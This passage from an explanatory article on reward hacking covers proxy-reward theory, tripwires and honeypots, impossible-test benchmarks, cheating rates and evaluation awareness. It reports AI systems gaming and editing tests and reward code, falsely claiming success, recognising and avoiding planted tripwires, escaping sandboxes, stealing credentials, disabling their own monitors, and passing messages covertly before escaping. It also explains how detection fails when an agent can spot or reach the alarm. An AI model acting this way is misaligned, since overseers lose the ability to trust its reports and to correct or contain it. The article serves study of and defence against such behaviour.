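- The robot cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else. Its observed reward is 0.6 on average, and so is its intended reward.
- The robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. Its observed reward is 0.5 and its intended reward is 1.5.

The observed reward now favours the worse policy. Skalse and colleagues proved that this is a general problem. If all stochastic policies are allowed, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

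The proof for policies that may depend on the past uses mixtures of the best and the worst policy. Suppose a policy has the same intended reward as a mixture that plays the best policy 70% of the time, but the same observed reward as a 50% mixture. A 60% mixture then has a lower intended reward and a higher observed reward than the policy, so the pair of reward functions is hackable. To avoid this, the two percentages must match for every policy, which means that both reward functions rank all policies the same way.

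This standard is very strict because it counts a pair as hackable even if training would never move from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, and they show that useful unhackable pairs always exist if the agent has only a finite number of policies. They still suggest treating learned reward functions as aids to training rather than as specifications to optimise.

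In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider the standard too restrictive to be useful and replace it with a comparison to a trusted policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before RLHF. They only require the observed and intended rewards to be correlated in the situations this policy encounters. Reward hacking then means that training on the observed reward produces a policy with a lower intended reward than the trusted policy. By this definition, a chatbot that learns to flatter its users isn't hacking its reward if it is still better overall than it was before RLHF.

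In a traffic simulation, for example, the intended reward is for short commutes and the observed reward is for high average speed. In normal traffic the two are correlated. An agent controlling some of the cars learned to block the on-ramps, which let highway traffic flow freely while other drivers waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation in normal traffic is not evidence of what happens when an agent does.

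The remedy is to keep the agent close to the trusted policy. Let r be the correlation between the two rewards, G the gain in observed reward over the trusted policy, and D the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the agent's situations and actions have moved from those of the trusted policy. With gains measured in standard deviations, Laidlaw and colleagues proved that the gain in intended reward is at least

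(G − √((1 − r²)D)) / r.

If r = 0.8, G = 1.6 and D = 4, the intended reward rises by at least 0.5. If the agent moves further from the trusted policy and D reaches 9, the lower bound falls to −0.25, and the agent may be doing worse than that policy. The theorem doesn't apply if the agent does things the trusted policy never does.

RLHF usually has a similar penalty, but it compares the actions two policies would take in a given situation, not the situations they end up in. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but over many steps, small differences in actions can add up. In a diabetes simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the trusted one at each step pushed blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

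The researchers tested the chi-squared penalty in five environments. The table shows the median intended reward over five runs, and higher is better:

| Environment | Trusted policy | Trained on observed reward | Observed reward with penalty | Trained on intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
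| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in all five settings. In the pandemic simulation, however, it achieved only a small part of the possible improvement, probably because the best policies were too different from the trusted one. The results are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the strength of the penalty using the intended reward, which designers normally can't measure.

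Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turned this approach into a worst-case method. Their agent considers every possible intended reward with the assumed correlation r, and maximises its performance under the least favourable one. This is like taking the minimum of an ensemble that contains every reward function consistent with the correlation. The worst case has an exact formula:

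rG − √((1 − r²)(D − G²)).

In the example with r = 0.8, G = 1.6 and D = 4, it guarantees a gain of 0.56 instead of 0.5.

In the same five environments, the new method did better than the earlier one in the worst case and remained competitive on the intended reward. In the language model test, an ordinary ensemble of reward models improved only slightly on the trusted policy and had a lower worst-case reward than the new method. Liu and colleagues could choose r without looking at the intended reward, by picking the value with the best worst-case result, but they acknowledge that no principled way to find the right value exists.

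Both methods also rely on a neural network to estimate how far the agent has strayed from the trusted policy. When Liu and colleagues trained this network more thoroughly, agents spent much less time in situations the trusted policy never visits. In the pandemic and glucose simulations, the network detected no such situations, which could mean that there were none or that it missed them.

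## Can planted weaknesses expose an agent that games its reward?

None of the methods above guarantees that an agent won't find a hack, so designers also need a way to notice one. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests tripwires, which work in three steps:

1. Designers plant a plausible weakness that the agent is able to exploit, but would leave alone if it were pursuing the intended goal.
2. They monitor the weakness.
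3. If the agent exploits it, the monitor alerts them and stops the agent immediately.

For example, designers could keep an office-cleaning robot's score in an unprotected file. The robot doesn't need to open this file to clean the office, so if it changes the score, it is almost certainly pursuing the reward itself.

A silent alarm is evidence of good behaviour only if the agent can find the weakness, can't tell that it is planted, and can't switch off the alarm. These conditions are hard to meet together, since a weakness that is easy to find may look planted.

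Amodei and colleagues did not expect tripwires to solve reward hacking, but thought they might reduce the risk or at least help diagnose it. They warned that a sufficiently capable agent might "see through" a tripwire and deliberately avoid it while still causing harm in less obvious ways. A triggered tripwire is therefore much more informative about an agent than an untriggered one.

### Early tests

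*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a simple test built on similar logic. An agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. A shortcut crosses a yellow tile, and the agent loses 30 points for crossing it only if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is. The intended behaviour is to take the long way every time, so the researchers grade the agent with a hidden score that always subtracts 30 points for crossing the tile. They compare the problem to the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test.

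Two standard learning algorithms, trained on this and several other gridworlds, learned to collect the observed reward but did poorly on the hidden scores wherever reward and score differed. Leike and colleagues had expected this, because nothing in the observed reward discourages the shortcut while the supervisor is away. One remedy they suggest is random inspections, which would give an agent a constant reason to act as if someone were watching.

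In "Sycophancy to Subterfuge" (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic studied language models that could edit their own reward code. They first trained the models on simple tasks that were easy to game. According to *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), the models then hacked more complex tasks, and sometimes changed both their reward function and their training code to get high reward and avoid detection. This is reward tampering in the strict sense, and the editable code was the planted weakness.

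### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

Zhong and colleagues built their own evaluation from existing programming benchmarks, in which a model writes code to a specification and automatic tests check it. They had a language model alter the tests to contradict the specification, for instance by changing a function's expected return value from the correct 4 to 5. In a second version, they kept the correct test and added a contradictory copy. They produced 349 tasks from real software projects and 103 hard algorithm puzzles, each in both versions. The instructions told models to stop and report flawed tests, and not to modify them. An honest model scores 0%, so any pass shows that the model cheated.

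GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the software tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9% of the puzzles with one altered value. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test, or created objects that count as equal to whatever the test compares them with.

Cheating rates depended heavily on the set-up, as these results for tasks with contradictory tests show:

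| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Puzzles | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | Software | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Option to give up and call a human | Software | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to give up and call a human | Software | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option to give up had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero for all models but also made them worse at the ordinary versions of the tasks.

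Zhong and colleagues also used the transcripts to test language models as monitors, which caught 86–89% of the cheating on puzzles but only 42–65% on the software tasks. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 made a change that contradicted its task and justified it as "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted this. Without the impossible tests, nobody could have been certain that the monitor was wrong.

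These rates don't show how often models cheat in ordinary work, because a model can only score on an impossible task by cheating. An agent that trips the tripwire proposed in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) could have scored honestly instead.

Anthropic runs similar tests. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of one of the company's 2026 system cards (the reports it publishes with new models), Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of impossible coding problems, or 20% when the prompt discouraged hacking. The rates for the older Claude Opus 4.6 were 45% and 37.5%, respectively. On impossible tasks in a computer's graphical interface, discouraging hacking in the prompt lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8% but raised Opus 4.6's from 24% to 31.6%.

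### How common is reward hacking now?

Recent estimates of how often agents game their reward range from most attempts to fewer than one in ten thousand, depending on what researchers count. The highest come from hard tasks with an opening to exploit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one benchmark. The survey also describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. An auditing model judged that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up a known solution instead of working one out in 63% of the tasks it solved on a software benchmark.

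Models also cheat on cybersecurity tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, checked 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 tasks. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions. The strictest instructions reduced the overall cheating rate from 33% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to.

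The rates are much lower in everyday use. Rogero reports that the research organisation Transluce examined real coding sessions and found high rates of false claims of success and of attempts to weaken monitoring or review, with severe cases in nearly 2% of the transcripts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around safeguards to finish a user's task. That figure covers only a narrow kind of misbehaviour, and only the cases that the monitoring caught.

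It is also unclear whether more capable models hack more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally do, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Cursor found far more hacking in newer models, but not in the GPT family. The type of training also seems to matter. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason substantially increases the rate of hacking. The latest models may be better. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

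All these numbers depend on how the hacks were detected. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), researchers first inspected runs with suspiciously high scores. When they read every run on the affected tasks, they found many more hacks, because many attempts had failed and so hadn't produced high scores. On another set of tasks, scores were capped at 1, so hacks didn't stand out, and the researchers had a second model flag suspicious runs. Both methods produced many false alarms. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared detection methods on programming problems that were easy to cheat on. A language model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and adding hidden tests helped very little.

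### What else a model learns from hacking

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found in "Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL" that a coding model gaming its tests can be a sign of something worse. Their model learned to hack in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its products. According to Rogero, learning to hack drastically increased other bad behaviour that the training had not targeted, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research.

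Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A stranger remedy, inoculation prompting, worked better. Developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, so a model that hacks is still following instructions. Rogero notes that researchers don't fully understand why this works and have found gaps in it. MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend it as one of several layers of protection.

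Anthropic researchers later repeated the experiment on a larger scale. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that hacking in training is a plausible cause of recent real incidents.

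Unlike the 2025 experiment, this one produced no evidence of research sabotage. The model appeared aligned whenever there was no clear grader or no way to gain reward by misbehaving, and the researchers say it was very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that anything was wrong. To catch a model like this, a tripwire's planted weakness has to offer a better score.

### Models that recognise the test

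Some models now behave differently when they know about a tripwire, much as Amodei and colleagues feared. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models with a honeypot, a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

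If designers planted ten independent tripwires like this one, an agent that tripped each with 34% probability would have a 1 − 0.66¹⁰, or about 98%, chance of tripping at least one. At 7%, the chance would be 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. An agent that recognised the tripwires and so tripped each only 7% of the time would have about a 48% chance of avoiding them all, even if it still cheated a third of the time elsewhere.

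The post describes its results as very tentative, but another of its findings supports the same conclusion. Fable 5.2 averaged about 10% on a set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for the next best model, yet it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task.

Models seem to be recognising tests more often. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often tell when they are being tested. Anthropic examined its models' internal activity during behavioural audits and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that these figures don't show how the behaviour changed or by how much.

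A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave better. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how the model, while searching the web for hard-to-find information, worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Rogero counts two successful attempts and sixteen failures.

One response is to make tests harder to recognise. *AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind project, plants opportunities for sabotage in real production code instead of artificial settings. In these tests, models usually misbehaved less when they recognised that they were being tested, but some misbehaved anyway. Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026) describes Anthropic's Siren, which uses realistic simulations.

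Suspicion may also deter an agent from exploiting real weaknesses. If it thinks any weakness could be a tripwire, it has a reason to leave them all alone. Random inspections rely on the same idea. But this works only while the agent can't tell planted weaknesses from real ones.

Using an alarm as a training signal may also teach a model to hide its hacking instead of stopping, which is a reason to keep some alarms out of training.

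### When the agent can reach the alarm

Two incidents at OpenAI in October 2026 show that agents can disable the alarms meant to monitor them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that an agent making a repair switched off automatic alerts to the security team. It had been told not to send messages during an earlier search of the company's chat system, and it took that instruction as a reason to suppress the alerts. Another agent, while moving a program, removed its monitor to match a reference version, then falsely told the user it had not. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

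OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation yet. Neither agent is known to have been seeking a reward, but the motive makes little difference for a tripwire, since a disabled alarm won't go off at the next hack. The obvious precaution is careful engineering that leaves the agent without permission to change the alarm, and OpenAI says it is making monitoring harder to disable.

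Even a working alarm is useful only if someone then stops the agent. Rogero describes how OpenAI models spent over two months exploiting an internal software system, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. OpenAI revoked the models' access and fixed the flaws they had used, but continued the training. Days later the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and shortly afterwards they escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face.
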